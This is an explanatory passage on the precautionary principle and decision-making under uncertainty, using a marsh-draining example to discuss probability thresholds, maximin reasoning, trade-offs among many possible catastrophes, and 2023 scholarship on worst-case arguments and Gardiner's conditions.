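A range for the probability of harm may be enough to make a decision. Draining the marsh now is better than leaving it alone only if the probability of harm is below 10/(10 + L), where L is the possible loss. That threshold is about 45 per cent if L is 12 and about 1 in 1,200 if L is 12,000. A town that can't estimate the probability may still be confident that it is higher than 1 in 1,200, and can then leave the marsh alone.

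Even without a range, people can compare what they would give up with what they would avoid. Suppose one option leads to a gain of 10 or a loss of 5, and another to a gain of 15 or a loss of 6. Maximin chooses the first because its worst loss is one unit smaller. That is a good reason if the extra unit of loss would mean someone's death, but a poor one if it is a little money and the larger gain would pay for a hospital.

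The comparison has to cover all the hazards people face. A country might know of 1,000 possible catastrophes whose probabilities nobody can estimate. If it spent whatever it took to rule out one of them, it might have nothing left for a serious but less extreme danger with a 90 per cent chance of happening.

Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023), in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, report that critics still find formulations of the principle too vague to guide decisions, although many regulations refer to it. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that precaution means giving extra weight to worse outcomes, even when people know exactly how likely those outcomes are. This view avoids an odd consequence of Gardiner's conditions. If a town knows that draining its marsh has exactly a 1 in 10 chance of drowning everyone, his rule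 no longer applies, although the town has as much reason to keep the marsh as one that doesn't know the probability.
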